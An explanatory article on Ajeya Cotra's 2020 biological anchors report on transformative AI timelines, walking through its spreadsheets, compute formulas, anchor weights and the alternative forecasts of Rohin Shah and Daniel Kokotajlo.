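# The open spreadsheets and notebooks of the biological anchors report on AI timelines

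## The files released in September 2020 and how they produce a date

*Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, usually shortened to Bio Anchors, is a draft report on when artificial intelligence might change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Such AI is called transformative AI, or TAI. Ajeya Cotra, a research analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, posted the report in September 2020 with the spreadsheets and Python code behind its forecast. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, using the human brain, the human genome and evolutionary history as points of comparison, and then estimated when somebody could afford that much. On Cotra's preferred inputs, the chance that somebody can afford it reaches 50% in 2052.

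Because the files were open, many readers put in their own numbers and got dates from about 2030 to 2055 and later. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander called the report the landmark AI timelines forecast of the early 2020s and credited it with getting a good deal right, but judged that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. Readers can search the files for the input that made the date so late, though they need some knowledge of how the files turn inputs into a year.

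### What Cotra released, and why as a draft

Cotra did the main work on the report between about May 2019 and July 2020, with an internal review before release, according to *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022). On 18 September 2020, Cotra released it in *Draft report on AI timelines*, a short post on LessWrong, a discussion forum with many readers in AI safety. The post linked to a Google Drive folder containing the model files and the report, split into four Google Docs. The AI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were technical advisers, but the conclusions were Cotra's own.

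Cotra had put most of the effort into the framework's structure and described the particular estimates as "very much in flux". Cotra had not yet incorporated some of the feedback received since July, and the conclusions did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. Cotra therefore asked readers not to spread the work in a "low-bandwidth way", for instance by posting its key graphs on Facebook or Twitter.

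FLOP here means a single arithmetic operation on a computer, and an anchor is a hypothesis that ties the amount of computation needed to train TAI to a biological quantity. The work is split among the model files as follows.

| File | What it does |
|---|---|
| Python notebook on Google Colab, *Biological anchor hypotheses for 2020 training computation requirements* | Builds a probability distribution over the FLOP needed under each anchor |
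| Template spreadsheet, *When required computation may be affordable* | Combines those distributions with prices, spending and algorithmic progress to give a probability for every year |
| Best-guess, aggressive and conservative spreadsheets | Copies of the template with Cotra's central, early and late inputs |
| Spreadsheet, *Extrapolations of data and compute to train models* | Supporting data on how training needs grow with model size |
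| Python notebook, *Compute price trends* | Supporting data on the price of computation |

Most reruns need only the spreadsheet. It has the notebook's distributions on a separate tab, and one row of cells shifts each anchor up or down by orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so a reader who thinks Cotra's requirement is a hundred times too high can enter −2 without editing the Python. The blank template gives all six anchors equal weight and assumes no algorithmic improvement, so its dates are meaningless until someone fills it in. The research organisation Ought helped Cotra integrate its forecasting platform, Elicit, into the notebook, which let readers see one another's estimates beside Cotra's.

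### From a brain to a training run

The calculation starts with the computing speed of the human brain. The brain has roughly 1e14 to 1e15 synapses (1e15 is a one followed by fifteen zeros), and each fires between once every ten seconds and twice a second. Cotra's central estimate for the brain is 1e15 FLOP per second. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) estimates that a transformative model would probably need about ten times that, or 1e16. Christiano had compared human technologies with their natural counterparts and found that the technologies tend to be ten to a thousand times worse in energy consumption, so a tenfold penalty is at the low end of that range.

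Strictly, the 1e16 figure is a rate per *subjective second*, the time a model takes to process as much material as a person handles in one second. For a language model, that is the time it takes to process three or four words.

Training compute depends on a model's size as well as the FLOP it uses per subjective second, because larger models need more data. A neural network's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Typical networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and Cotra expected a transformative model to process between 0.1 and 10 inputs per subjective second. A model using 1e16 FLOP per subjective second would therefore have between 1e13 and 1e17 parameters. Cotra centred the estimate on 3e14, slightly below the number of synapses in a brain.

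The amount of data then follows from a scaling law, an empirical regularity in how existing models train. Cotra took the number of data points to grow as the parameter count to the power 0.8, so that doubling the parameters raises the data requirement by about 74%. The full formula is

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^0.8

where *F* is the model's FLOP per subjective second, *P* its number of parameters and *K* a constant of about 1,700. *H* is the effective horizon length: how many subjective seconds of experience the model needs to get one meaningful piece of feedback.

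Cotra worked a small case by hand. Suppose a developer wants a model, bigger than a bee's brain and smaller than a mouse's, that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. Set *F* to 1e11, *P* to 3e9 and *H* to 3,600 seconds, on the assumption that an hour of play is needed to tell a good learner from a bad one. The answer is about 2e25 FLOP, or $200 million at 2020 prices, which Cotra offered as a reason why nobody had built such a thing. (The line as printed has 1e11 in the place of *P*, but the stated result follows only from 3e9.)

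Cotra was most uncertain about *H*, and considered anything from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible. The horizon is short for a model that predicts the next word of a text, because it gets feedback at every word, and long for a model that spends subjective years on a novel before anyone judges the result. Cotra's argument for long horizons is that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Evolution seems to have selected for that ability over generations lasting months or years, so it may take a similar amount of experience to tell which of two models learns better.

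The argument for short horizons is that training may not have to wait for long-term results. Human raters can immediately reward behaviour they expect to have good results later, and long reasoning can be broken into short steps. Several researchers also told Cotra that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the training compute anyway.

A tab in the extrapolations spreadsheet shows how much this disagreement affects the effective horizon. In it, a fraction *q* of the training data goes to the skills with the shortest horizon, the same fraction of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on up to 32 years. Nobody had evidence that could settle the value of *q*, and the effective horizon falls from 4.4 subjective years when *q* is 0.2 to 15 subjective minutes when it is 0.8.

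### Six anchors and their weights

Cotra handled the uncertainty by splitting the range of horizons into three bands and treating each as a separate anchor. The short-horizon anchor covers 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds, the medium-horizon anchor covers 1,000 seconds to about twelve days, and the long-horizon anchor covers twelve days to 32 years. Within each band, every order of magnitude is equally likely. All three anchors use the brain-based speed and the parameter count derived from it.

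The genome anchor keeps the brain's speed but shrinks the model to 7.5e8 parameters, the number of bytes in the human genome, and uses a horizon of 1 to 32 years. The idea is that evolution searched over compact genomes that coded for large brains, and human designers might be able to do the same. Cotra was sceptical because mice have a genome of about the same size as ours. On this reasoning, the game-learning model above should have cost a little over $2 million, but researchers had tried to build such models without success.

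For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied the brain's 1e15 FLOP per second by the billion seconds it takes to reach age 32, which gives 1e24 FLOP. She then raised the median a thousandfold because existing models learn from far more experience than a person does. GPT-3, a language model, was trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text. The evolution anchor counts the computation done by all nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed an average population of 1e21 creatures, each with the computing power of a nematode worm (1e4 FLOP per second), over 1e16 seconds, for a total of 1e41 FLOP.

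Some of these distributions gave meaningful probability to amounts of computation that companies could already buy, though no company had produced TAI. Cotra therefore lowered the probability of small requirements, using AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, as the reference point. AlphaStar used about 1e23 FLOP and cost around $1 million to train. Cotra set the probability of any requirement below 1e23 FLOP to zero, made no reduction above 1e27, and tapered the reduction smoothly between the two. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and less than 5% of each of the others'. It also raised the lifetime anchor's median from 1e27 to 1e28 FLOP.

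The table gives the result for each anchor, along with the weight Cotra put on that anchor being the workable route that needs the least compute. The requirements are for 2020 algorithms. Better algorithms lower them over time, but Cotra capped the total reduction separately for each anchor.

| Anchor | Weight | Median 2020 requirement (FLOP) | Algorithmic ceiling | Lowest the median can fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
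| Lifetime | 5% | 1e28 | 100-fold | 1e26 |
| Short horizon | 20% | 1e31 | 100-fold | 1e29 |
| Genome | 10% | 3e33 | 1,000-fold | 3e30 |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3e34 | 1,000-fold | 3e31 |
| Long horizon | 15% | 1e38 | 10,000-fold | 1e34 |
| Evolution | 10% | 1e41 | 100,000-fold | 1e36 |
| None of these | 10% | above all anchors | – | – |

Cotra set the weights by working down from the evolution anchor, first giving a 90% chance that its amount of computation or less would be enough. The reason was that machine learning had matched some evolved abilities, such as recognising objects, with a tiny fraction of the computation evolution used. Cotra then gave an 80% chance that the long-horizon anchor's amount or less would be enough. The lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors got 35% between them, and the medium-horizon anchor got 30% as the single most likely. That left 15% for the long-horizon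 anchor and 10% for the evolution anchor. Cotra admitted that these were intuitions on which people could differ, and could see how someone might say a third instead of 80%.

The medians are less precise than they look in the table. Putting the central values of *F*, *P* and *H* into the formula gives about 2e32 for the short-horizon anchor, roughly twenty times Cotra's stated median. The notebook combines whole distributions, and the medians of skewed and linked quantities do not simply multiply. A 2022 visual summary by the research organisation Epoch AI gives 1e32 for the short horizon and 1e37 for the long one, and also swaps their weights. The values above follow part 3 of the report, but a difference of a factor of ten either way is within their uncertainty.

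### What a buyer can afford

The other half of the model is about money. Much of Cotra's reasoning about it comes from part 4 of the report, which Hadshar quotes at length in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*.

Cotra assumed that one dollar bought 1e17 FLOP in 2020 and that this amount would double every 2.5 years, reaching 4e17 in 2025. The price of computation had fallen more slowly between 2008 and 2018 than before, but the earlier, faster trend had lasted much longer and continued through more than one change of hardware, so Cotra chose a rate between the two. One foreseeable source of improvement was chips designed for deep learning, which might cut costs about sixfold, with a factor of three from moving data around less and a factor of two from using less precise arithmetic. The spreadsheet caps the improvement at 1e24 FLOP per dollar, which the 2.5-year trend would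 reach in the late 2070s.

Cotra had not interviewed any hardware experts and thought these forecasts were the most likely in the report to be "knowably mistaken". The starting price turned out to be too high, and Cotra corrected it in August 2022.

The spending input is the most that any actor would pay for the computation in one final training run. Cotra put this at $1 billion in 2025, which would require spending to double about every six months from a few million dollars in 2020. After 2025 it doubles every two years, a pace Cotra worked out backwards from an estimate for 2040. The largest technology companies held $50 billion to $100 billion or more in cash, were worth roughly ten times that, and might borrow 10% to 50% of their market value for a project as lucrative as TAI, so they could fund a project in the hundreds of billions. Since the whole project costs perhaps two to ten times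 as much as its final run, about $100 billion would be available for the run.

Going from $1 billion to $100 billion in fifteen years actually takes a doubling every 2.3 years, which Cotra rounded to two, and the rounding lifts the 2040 figure to about $180 billion. (Hadshar's comparison lists 2.5 years for this input.)

Spending cannot double forever, so Cotra capped it at 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, which she assumed would grow at 3% a year. She compared this with the Manhattan Project, which cost about 1.7% of a year's American GDP, spread over five years, and Apollo, which cost about 3.6% over its four peak years.

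Algorithmic progress reduces the computation needed to train TAI. Cotra's main evidence was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved every 16 months. Cotra thought that pace too fast for TAI, because researchers can aim directly at a fixed image-recognition benchmark but can't yet measure progress on a transformative task. The halving times in the best-guess sheet therefore run from 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, with 3 years for the short horizon. The sheet also allows less total improvement for anchors that start low, on the view that if TAI already needs little computation, there is less waste left to remove. Cotra spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component of the model.

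### How the spreadsheet finds a year

The supply of computation in a given year is FLOP per dollar multiplied by the dollars somebody would spend. The probability that TAI is affordable by year *Y* is the probability that the requirement in that year is no larger than the supply:

P(*Y*) = sum over anchors of [weight × probability that the anchor's requirement in year *Y* ≤ supply in year *Y*]

The table below simplifies the calculation by using medians. It uses Cotra's inputs, hard limits and an American GDP of $21 trillion in 2020. The short-horizon requirement halves every 3 years, and the medium-horizon requirement halves every 2 years, which is the fast end of Cotra's range.

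| Year | FLOP per dollar | Largest run | Supply (FLOP) | Short-horizon median | Medium-horizon median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4e17 | $1 billion | 4e26 | 3e30 | 5e33 |
| 2030 | 1.6e18 | $6 billion | 9e27 | 1e30 | 9e32 |
| 2035 | 6.4e18 | $32 billion | 2.0e29 | 3.1e29 | 1.7e32 |
| 2036 | 8.4e18 | $45 billion | 3.8e29 | 2.5e29 | 1.2e32 |
| 2040 | 2.6e19 | $180 billion | 4.6e30 | 1e29 | 3e31 |
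| 2043 | 5.9e19 | $415 billion | 2.4e31 | 1e29 | 3e31 |
| 2044 | 7.8e19 | $430 billion | 3.3e31 | 1e29 | 3e31 |

Supply overtakes the short-horizon median between 2035 and 2036. It overtakes the medium-horizon median late in 2043, when algorithms have been at their ceiling for nearly four years and spending has just reached the GDP cap. By the same arithmetic, supply overtakes the lifetime anchor around 2027 or 2028, the long-horizon anchor in the 2060s and the evolution anchor in the late 2070s.

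The limits strongly affect the spacing of these dates. In the early 2030s, prices fall while spending grows and algorithms improve, so the gap on the short-horizon anchor closes by a factor of ten every 2.7 years. Once algorithms have hit their ceiling and spending can grow only with the economy, nearly all further progress comes from falling prices, and closing the gap by a factor of ten takes about seven and a half years. An error of the same size in the requirement therefore shifts a late date almost three times as far as an early one.

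In the real spreadsheet, the curves bend gradually as they approach their limits instead of turning at corners, which slows progress somewhat before a limit binds. The spreadsheet also uses whole distributions, which is why the overall median comes later than 2043. When the amount of affordable compute reaches an anchor's median, it covers only half of that anchor's probability. Late in 2043, the medium-horizon anchor contributes 15 of its 30 percentage points. Even if the lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors were fully covered by then, they would add only 35 more, for a total of 50%. But each of those three has a long upper tail that is still out of reach, and the two anchors that require the most compute have contributed little.

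The model has no estimate of how much computation would be enough in the "none of these" case, which has a 10% probability. In part 3 Cotra assumed that TAI would not arrive this century in that case, and called the assumption somewhat conservative. The spreadsheet has one cell for the probability of "none of these" in 2025 and another for 2100, with best-guess inputs of 10% and 3%.

### The dates that come out

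With the best-guess inputs, the probability that TAI is affordable is about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, an earlier summary by Alexander, describes the same curve as reaching 10% by 2031 and 50% by 2052. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 when stating a forecast for TAI, because 2052 would have implied more confidence than the inputs could support.

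The aggressive and conservative spreadsheets show how far Cotra thought a reasonable person might move the inputs. In the conservative sheet, the largest training run of 2025 costs $300 million, compared with $1 billion in the best-guess sheet. The aggressive inputs bring the median forward to about 2040. Some accounts give the conservative median as 2080 and others as 2090. The range Cotra regarded as plausible for the median therefore spans at least forty years, and each forecast has its own spread around its median.

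### Why affordable computation is not the same as TAI

The spreadsheet computes the probability that somebody could pay for a large enough training run. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, warned in *Forecasting Transformative AI* on Cold Takes that its curve is only roughly the probability of transformative AI itself by a given year. The actual probability could be higher or lower.

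TAI could arrive later than the date when the computation to train it becomes affordable. The estimates assume that suitable training data and environments exist, and the 2020 requirement already allows researchers two to five years to design the system. If the data do not exist, or a government forbids the training run, being able to pay for the computation will not be enough. Epoch AI reports that Cotra thinks the model overstates the chance of TAI in the near term for this sort of reason.

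TAI could also arrive sooner. The model covers only one route, in which a developer trains a single enormous network with methods descended from those of 2020. Over several decades researchers may well find a cheaper and very different route, so Cotra expected the model to understate the probability of TAI late in the century. Karnofsky argues in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the model assumes brute-force training will produce TAI, which it almost certainly won't. He considers the forecast useful mainly as a rough limit on how long TAI is likely to take, which would make 2052 closer to a late estimate than a central one.

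In 2020, Cotra's overall view was close to the model's output, with roughly a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and even odds by about 2050. Other ways of thinking about timelines changed this estimate little in either direction.

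## Rohin Shah's timeline and the forecasts shown in the notebook

Rohin Shah, editor of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, was the first reader to publish a full rerun of the forecast. Using Cotra's spreadsheet, he got a median of about 2055 for TAI, slightly later than Cotra's. He published the forecast with a long summary of the report, which he posted as a comment under Cotra's announcement and made the subject of issue 121 of the newsletter on 14 October 2020. Scott Alexander later drew on the summary for Astral Codex Ten.

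Shah adopted the resulting curve as a personal timeline instead of treating it as one consideration among several, and said few quantitative models are compelling enough to use this way. Shah changed the anchor weights and the spending forecast, then moved the forecast later to account for problems the model leaves out.

### New weights for the anchors

Shah gave the genome anchor no weight, thinking that researchers were unlikely to build a model with so few parameters and that the usual scaling law probably wouldn't apply to it anyway. Cotra had offered another reading, in which the genome limits how many data points it takes to learn long-horizon behaviour. Shah took that as fairly weak evidence about how to divide the weight among the three horizon lengths.

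Another commenter, Steve, objected to the analogy behind the genome anchor. People learn a lot during their lives, so an adult brain contains far more information than the genome. Steve compared the genome to hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training, and a whole human life to one training run. Finding good settings might then take 10 to 100 runs, though Steve said this guess was based on nothing in particular. A reader who accepts Steve's comparison should probably move the genome anchor's weight towards the lifetime anchor, which Shah did not do.

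| Anchor | Cotra's weight | Shah's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 20% | 30% |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 40% |
| Long horizon | 15% | 10% |
| Genome | 10% | 0% |
| Lifetime, evolution and "none of these" together | 25% | 20%, if the total is 100% |

Shah's three published weights add up to 80%. With Cotra's figures in the last row, the total would be 105%, so Shah must have cut five points somewhere, but he did not say where.

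Cotra based her case for long horizons on meta-learning, the ability to pick up new skills efficiently. Shah replied that if meta-learning turned out to need a huge amount of computation, developers could train directly on a transformative task with a shorter horizon. He argued that even scientific research should not have a very long horizon. If every data point took a scientist a full year of work, the horizon would be only 2,000 working hours, or about 7e6 seconds.

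That is near the bottom of the long-horizon band, which starts at 1e6 seconds and has about 70% of its probability above 7e6 seconds. Shah considered even 7e6 a very conservative overestimate. Shah did expect developers to train something like a meta-learner in practice, but suspected that it would not need such long horizons on average.

The new weights bring the date forward. In effect, they move the genome anchor's ten points to the short-horizon anchor, which needs about 30 times less computation once algorithms have reached their ceilings. The medium-horizon anchor gains another ten points, five of them from the long-horizon anchor, which needs about 300 times as much computation as the medium-horizon one.

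If the missing five points came from the evolution anchor or from "none of these", Shah's weights move the median about three years earlier. They add about six percentage points to the probability in 2052, when Cotra's curve is rising by about two points a year. If the five points came from the lifetime anchor, the weights add only about one point and the median hardly moves. These are rough estimates that treat each anchor's requirement as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of about 2.6 orders of magnitude.

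### Less spending and a later arrival

Cotra forecast a $1 billion training run in 2025. Shah assumed that the whole project would cost ten times as much, or $10 billion, and compared this with Google's research and development budget of $26 billion a year. The project would take about 40% of one year's budget, or 10% of the budget for four years. Even if Google did not count it as research, it would take 2% of the company's total spending over those four years. Shah would not rule this out but found it remarkably high for something only five years away, and thought Cotra's spending forecasts were closer to upper bounds than to predictions.

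Lower spending makes the date later, but by how much depends on which cells change, and Shah did not publish the new figures. If the largest run of 2025 costs $300 million, as in Cotra's conservative sheet, and everything else stays the same, spending reaches the cap of 1% of GDP around 2046, a few years later than in the best-guess sheet. Spending is the same from then on, so a median around 2050 would barely move. If spending is instead a third of Cotra's figure in every year, including the cap, the shortfall is permanent. By the late 2040s almost all progress comes from falling prices, which take about three and a half years to make up a factor of three. That delay would cancel the whole gain from the new weights.

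Not everyone in the thread thought the spending forecast was too high. A commenter called Vaniver suggested that multinational companies might depend more on the world economy than on any one country's, which could raise the cap by two or three doublings. Cotra had considered using world output but would then have wanted a smaller percentage, because coordination is weaker across the world than within something the size of a nation. Another commenter thought growth in spending would depend on whether AI companies could keep competitors out. If they could, they would reinvest their profits and a $1 billion run was plausible. If competitors could easily copy their products, spending might stop growing after the first $100 million run that failed to make a profit. Cotra expected the industry to be somewhere between these extremes.

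Shah's remaining change is to add a delay to the model's output. Cotra thought the reasons for TAI to come before or after the model's date roughly cancelled out, but Shah put more weight on the obstacles. A transformative model has to be reliable, robust and aligned (doing what its developers intend) before a developer can make money from it. A public backlash might also delay deployment. If this had been the only disagreement with Cotra, Shah would have moved the median from 2050 to 2055 or 2060.

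All the changes together gave about 2055, so the new weights and the lower spending cannot have moved the model's own median far. They shift it in opposite directions, and together they probably moved it zero to five years earlier.

Another reason Shah's changes nearly cancel is that taking weight off long horizons removes some of Cotra's allowance for unforeseen problems, while delaying the final date puts an allowance back. Shah later recalled that Cotra had put some of the weight on long horizons and evolution out of a general feeling that some problem would come up. Shah shared the feeling but disliked that way of handling it, and preferred to push the final date back.

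Shah later thought the timeline was slightly too long and suggested a median of perhaps 2045, mainly because the model does not include AI speeding up AI research before TAI arrives. According to Astral Codex Ten, Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy added a term for this in a 2023 version of the model.

### The check using scaling laws for transfer

Shah had another reason for preferring shorter horizons. A developer could do most of the training on a task with quick feedback, such as predicting text, and need much less data from the long-horizon task. A paper called *Scaling Laws for Transfer* then gave a formula for how much such pretraining is worth, and Shah used it to estimate the saving. The formula is

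*D*ₜ = 19,000 × *D*₆^0.18 × *N*^0.38

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D*₆ is the number of data points from the new task, and *D*ₜ is the number of extra data points that the pretraining replaces.

Shah supposed that the transformative task had a horizon 1e7 times as long as the pretraining task. If *M* is the computation needed to train a transformative model from scratch on a short-horizon task, the long-horizon task would take 1e7 × *M*. The trick was to make the model *c* times larger, because a larger model gets more out of pretraining. The steps are:

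1. Pretraining a model *c* times larger takes *c*^0.8 times as much data, so it takes *c*^1.8 times as much computation.
2. The model needs the equivalent of 1e13 long-horizon data points. If nearly all of them come from transfer, the formula leaves about 7.7e17 × *c*^−2.1 to collect from the task itself.
3. Adding the costs of the two stages gives *M* × (*c*^1.8 + 7.7e11 × *c*^−2.1).

The total is lowest when *c* is 1,163, at about 6e5 × *M*. This is about 16 times less than 1e7 × *M*, a reduction of a little over one order of magnitude. Shah had expected a couple of orders of magnitude, so the timeline did not change much.

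Shah called the calculation "super bogus". The constants came from models trained on text and then adapted to computer code, and they might be quite different for TAI. It was also unclear whether the formula would hold for such large models.

In the sum in step 3, Shah also applied the larger model size only to pretraining, but a model 1,163 times larger uses 1,163 times as much computation on every long-horizon data point as well. With the missing factor of *c* included, the total at that size is about 3e8 × *M*, more than 30 times the computation needed to train from scratch, and making the model larger never reduces the total. The formula therefore does not support even the one order of magnitude. Shah's other arguments for shorter horizons do not depend on this formula.

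The LessWrong question *How do scaling laws work for fine-tuning?* (2021) concerned new work in which researchers adapted a pretrained model to very different tasks by changing only 0.1% of its parameters. The questioner wondered whether this meant a thousand times fewer training steps, and how that could fit with Shah's estimate. A later post, *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, supports Shah's general point that if most of the training uses short-horizon tasks, putting the final task's full horizon into the forecasting model overestimates the computation. But it acknowledges that AI models will probably need some training at longer horizons.

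### The other forecasts in the notebook

Shah used the spreadsheet, but readers could also enter estimates in the Python notebook through Elicit, Ought's forecasting platform, without having to write a probability distribution in code. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) explains that users could enter percentiles, or divide the possible answers into ranges and give each a probability. Elicit then drew a full curve and showed what else the entries implied, so that users could adjust them. It accepted ranges that overlapped or contradicted each other. Users could also attach notes to their estimates, keep earlier versions and ask other people for their own estimates.

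Readers of Cotra's notebook answered questions such as how many FLOP per second a transformative model would use, how many data points its training would take and how likely each anchor was. The notebook used their answers to calculate a curve giving the probability of TAI by each year. An Ought employee replied to Cotra's post with a screenshot showing the reader's curve beside those of Cotra, Davidson and Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI. Readers could open each forecaster's explanations under "Notes".

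These curves were less independent than three separate forecasts would be. Ought noted that the experts Cotra consulted had estimated parameters from their earlier research and expertise rather than building their own models. Comparing the curves could show how much informed people disagreed about the inputs, but not whether the model's structure was wrong, because a structural mistake would affect every curve.

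Davidson's and Hilton's forecasts appear in the discussion only as curves in the screenshot, and nobody there wrote down their medians or inputs. Elicit has changed a great deal. In the interview *Supervise the Process of AI Research*, Jungwon Byun and Andreas Stuhlmüller of Elicit discuss a product that automates literature reviews. The comparison in the notebook depended on the older forecasting platform, so it may well no longer work, but the spreadsheet doesn't need that platform.

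### Wider uncertainty about the inputs

A commenter called abergal, who hadn't run the model, proposed two changes to its inputs. One was to widen the uncertainty about how the computation a transformative model uses compares with the brain's. Cotra had allowed an extra two orders of magnitude of standard deviation. Abergal wanted something closer to three to five, partly because the brain is much more interconnected than the average neural network of 2020.

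This would widen the forecast a great deal. In Cotra's formula, the parameter count rises in proportion to the model's speed, so training compute grows as the 1.8th power of that speed. A standard deviation of three orders of magnitude in speed becomes 5.4 orders of magnitude in training compute, and a standard deviation of five becomes nine. The medium-horizon anchor has a median of 3e34 FLOP, so a standard deviation of nine orders of magnitude gives a one-standard-deviation range of 3e25 to 3e43 FLOP. The low end is below the lifetime anchor's median, and the high end is above the evolution anchor's median.

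Cotra replied that such extreme sizes blur the anchors together, since a very small brain-based model fits better with the lifetime anchor, and a very large one with the evolution anchor or beyond it. She also thought it somewhat arbitrary how to divide the uncertainty between model size and the scaling law. She had found it easier to aim first for roughly five orders of magnitude of uncertainty either way in training compute, on top of each anchor, and then divide that between the two inputs.

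Abergal also proposed a broad probability distribution for algorithmic progress. Several independent processes might each limit how fast algorithms improve, and the slowest would then determine the overall rate. Cotra agreed that the model should include this uncertainty and that it would be wide. She listed it among the most important subjects for further research, along with effective horizon length and model size. The best-guess spreadsheet has only one halving time for each anchor, so a reader who wants to try abergal's idea has to run the spreadsheet several times with different halving times and average the yearly probabilities.

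## Daniel Kokotajlo's median of about 2030 and the dispute over adjustable models

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later became lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, got a median of about 2030 from Cotra's spreadsheet. That is more than twenty years earlier than Cotra's result and ten years earlier than the most aggressive median she considered plausible. If readers can get either 2030 or 2050 by changing the inputs, the resulting date may only reflect what they already believed.

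### What rests on memory

The 2030 figure comes from Kokotajlo's later recollections. In December 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had attacked Cotra's method in 2021, posted *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He asked readers to correct his account of what Open Philanthropy used to think about AI. In the LessWrong discussion, Kokotajlo recalled that he had gone through the spreadsheet, thought about each parameter and adjusted it, and ended up with a median of something like 2030. He added "iirc" (if I recall correctly) and did not list the new values.

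He had given a slightly different account on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he posts as kokotajlod. He wrote that it was enough to replace Cotra's 2020 compute requirement with one he found reasonable and leave the other inputs alone. He added that a more extreme requirement than Cotra's could push the date arbitrarily far into the future. This comment also dates from long after the report, since it mentions the cost of GPT-4. The two accounts are compatible if the other changes roughly cancelled out, but neither comment includes an edited spreadsheet.

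Older records are consistent with a median of about 2030, but they don't show the rerun. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a short document called *The Master Argument for <10-year Timelines*, so he was already arguing for a date around 2030 or earlier. A commenter on Cotra's announcement also made a rough estimate from Steve's guess of 10 to 100 lifetime-long training runs. Reading Cotra's charts by eye and keeping her other assumptions, the commenter got a 50% chance by about 2035.

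On Cotra's figures for prices and spending, the largest training run in 2030 would use about 9e27 FLOP. On her inputs, better algorithms would by then have cut the compute needed to train a transformative model roughly tenfold for the anchors that need less compute. A median of 2030 therefore implies a median requirement of about 1e29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Cotra's weights and medians put that requirement at around 1e35 FLOP. If Kokotajlo changed only the requirement, his median for it was about a million times lower than hers.

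### Kokotajlo's objections in 2020 and how to enter them

Kokotajlo gave some of his reasons within days of the report's release, in a comment under Cotra's post. He first objected to how Cotra had lowered the probability of small requirements because no company had yet built TAI. He agreed that the deep learning boom was smaller than one would expect if TAI were only one order of magnitude away, but it was also much bigger than one would expect if TAI were fifteen away, so large requirements should lose probability too. He thought both adjustments should be small, because they relied on armchair guesses about what markets would look like just before TAI, and companies might have failed to notice what they could already build.

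Cotra replied that the model accounts for the two kinds of evidence in different places. Evidence against small requirements affects only some orders of magnitude within each anchor, so she cut off part of each distribution. Evidence against large requirements can go into the anchor weights, and she had already included it there by giving the long-horizon and evolution anchors less weight than the short-horizon and medium-horizon ones.

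Kokotajlo's other objections concerned GPT-3, the most impressive model he knew of. Its performance had improved steadily with size, and he thought that four more orders of magnitude on the same trend would produce something really exciting. GPT-3 also had only a thousandth as many parameters as the brain has synapses, so he thought a model that matched the brain's count and trained for the equivalent of 30 years might begin to be transformative. He acknowledged that this conflicted with the scaling laws and that people benefit from evolved instincts. Still, in case the laws were wrong or did not apply, he wanted to add at least a couple of percentage points to the chance that TAI needed only a few more orders of magnitude.

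Cotra told him how to enter each view:

- A reader who thinks a scaled-up GPT would be transformative should put heavy weight on the short-horizon anchor. The reader could also narrow its range of horizons, for instance from 1–1,000 subjective seconds to 0.1–30.
- A reader who thinks a brain-sized model could learn enough in 30 subjective years should raise the weight of the lifetime anchor. Cotra considered this view unlikely but not crazy.

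She also pointed out that the brain-based anchors already put substantial probability on much smaller models and on data needs that grow more slowly with model size than anyone had yet demonstrated.

The table shows roughly how far these changes move the date. It compares median requirements with Cotra's forecasts of supply and gives weight only to the anchors named in each row. The settings are illustrative because Kokotajlo did not publish his.

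| Where all the weight goes | Median 2020 requirement (FLOP) | When supply reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, 1–1,000 seconds | 1e31 | 2035–2036 |
| Short horizon, 0.1–30 seconds | 5e29 | about 2032 |
| Half on the row above, half on lifetime | 7e28 | about 2030 |
| Lifetime | 1e28 | 2027–2028 |

Even with all the weight on the narrowed short-horizon anchor, the median is a little after 2030. To reach 2030, a reader has to put a lot of weight on the lifetime anchor, lower the requirements, or make algorithms improve faster. Kokotajlo suspected that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra projected, which fits his memory of changing several parameters.

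Kokotajlo's curve reaches a 50% chance of TAI by about 2030. Cotra's own alternative settings were much more cautious. She gave the short-horizon and lifetime anchors a combined weight of 25% in the best-guess sheet and 50% in the aggressive one. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists the resulting chances of TAI by 2036 as 2% on her conservative settings, 18% on her best-guess settings and 45% on her aggressive ones.

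By November 2023 Kokotajlo was giving somewhat different reasons. In *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue with Cotra and the researcher Ege Erdil, he and Cotra both forecast by asking how much compute TAI needs and when somebody will have it. When the host, habryka, asked which of his beliefs the others would most dispute, Kokotajlo replied that his estimate of the compute required was centred a few orders of magnitude below Cotra's. He was less enthusiastic about comparing AI with the human brain than Cotra was, or than he had once been. Like Shah, he also doubted that horizon length mattered as much as Cotra thought.

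### One model for everyone's timeline

Kokotajlo called Cotra's report the best thing anyone had written about AI timelines, although he strongly disagreed with her date. In another comment under her post, he compared her model to climate models. He thought extrapolating AI performance was like extending a graph of past temperatures. He considered it no better to list reasons why progress might speed up or slow down, or to poll people with loosely relevant credentials.

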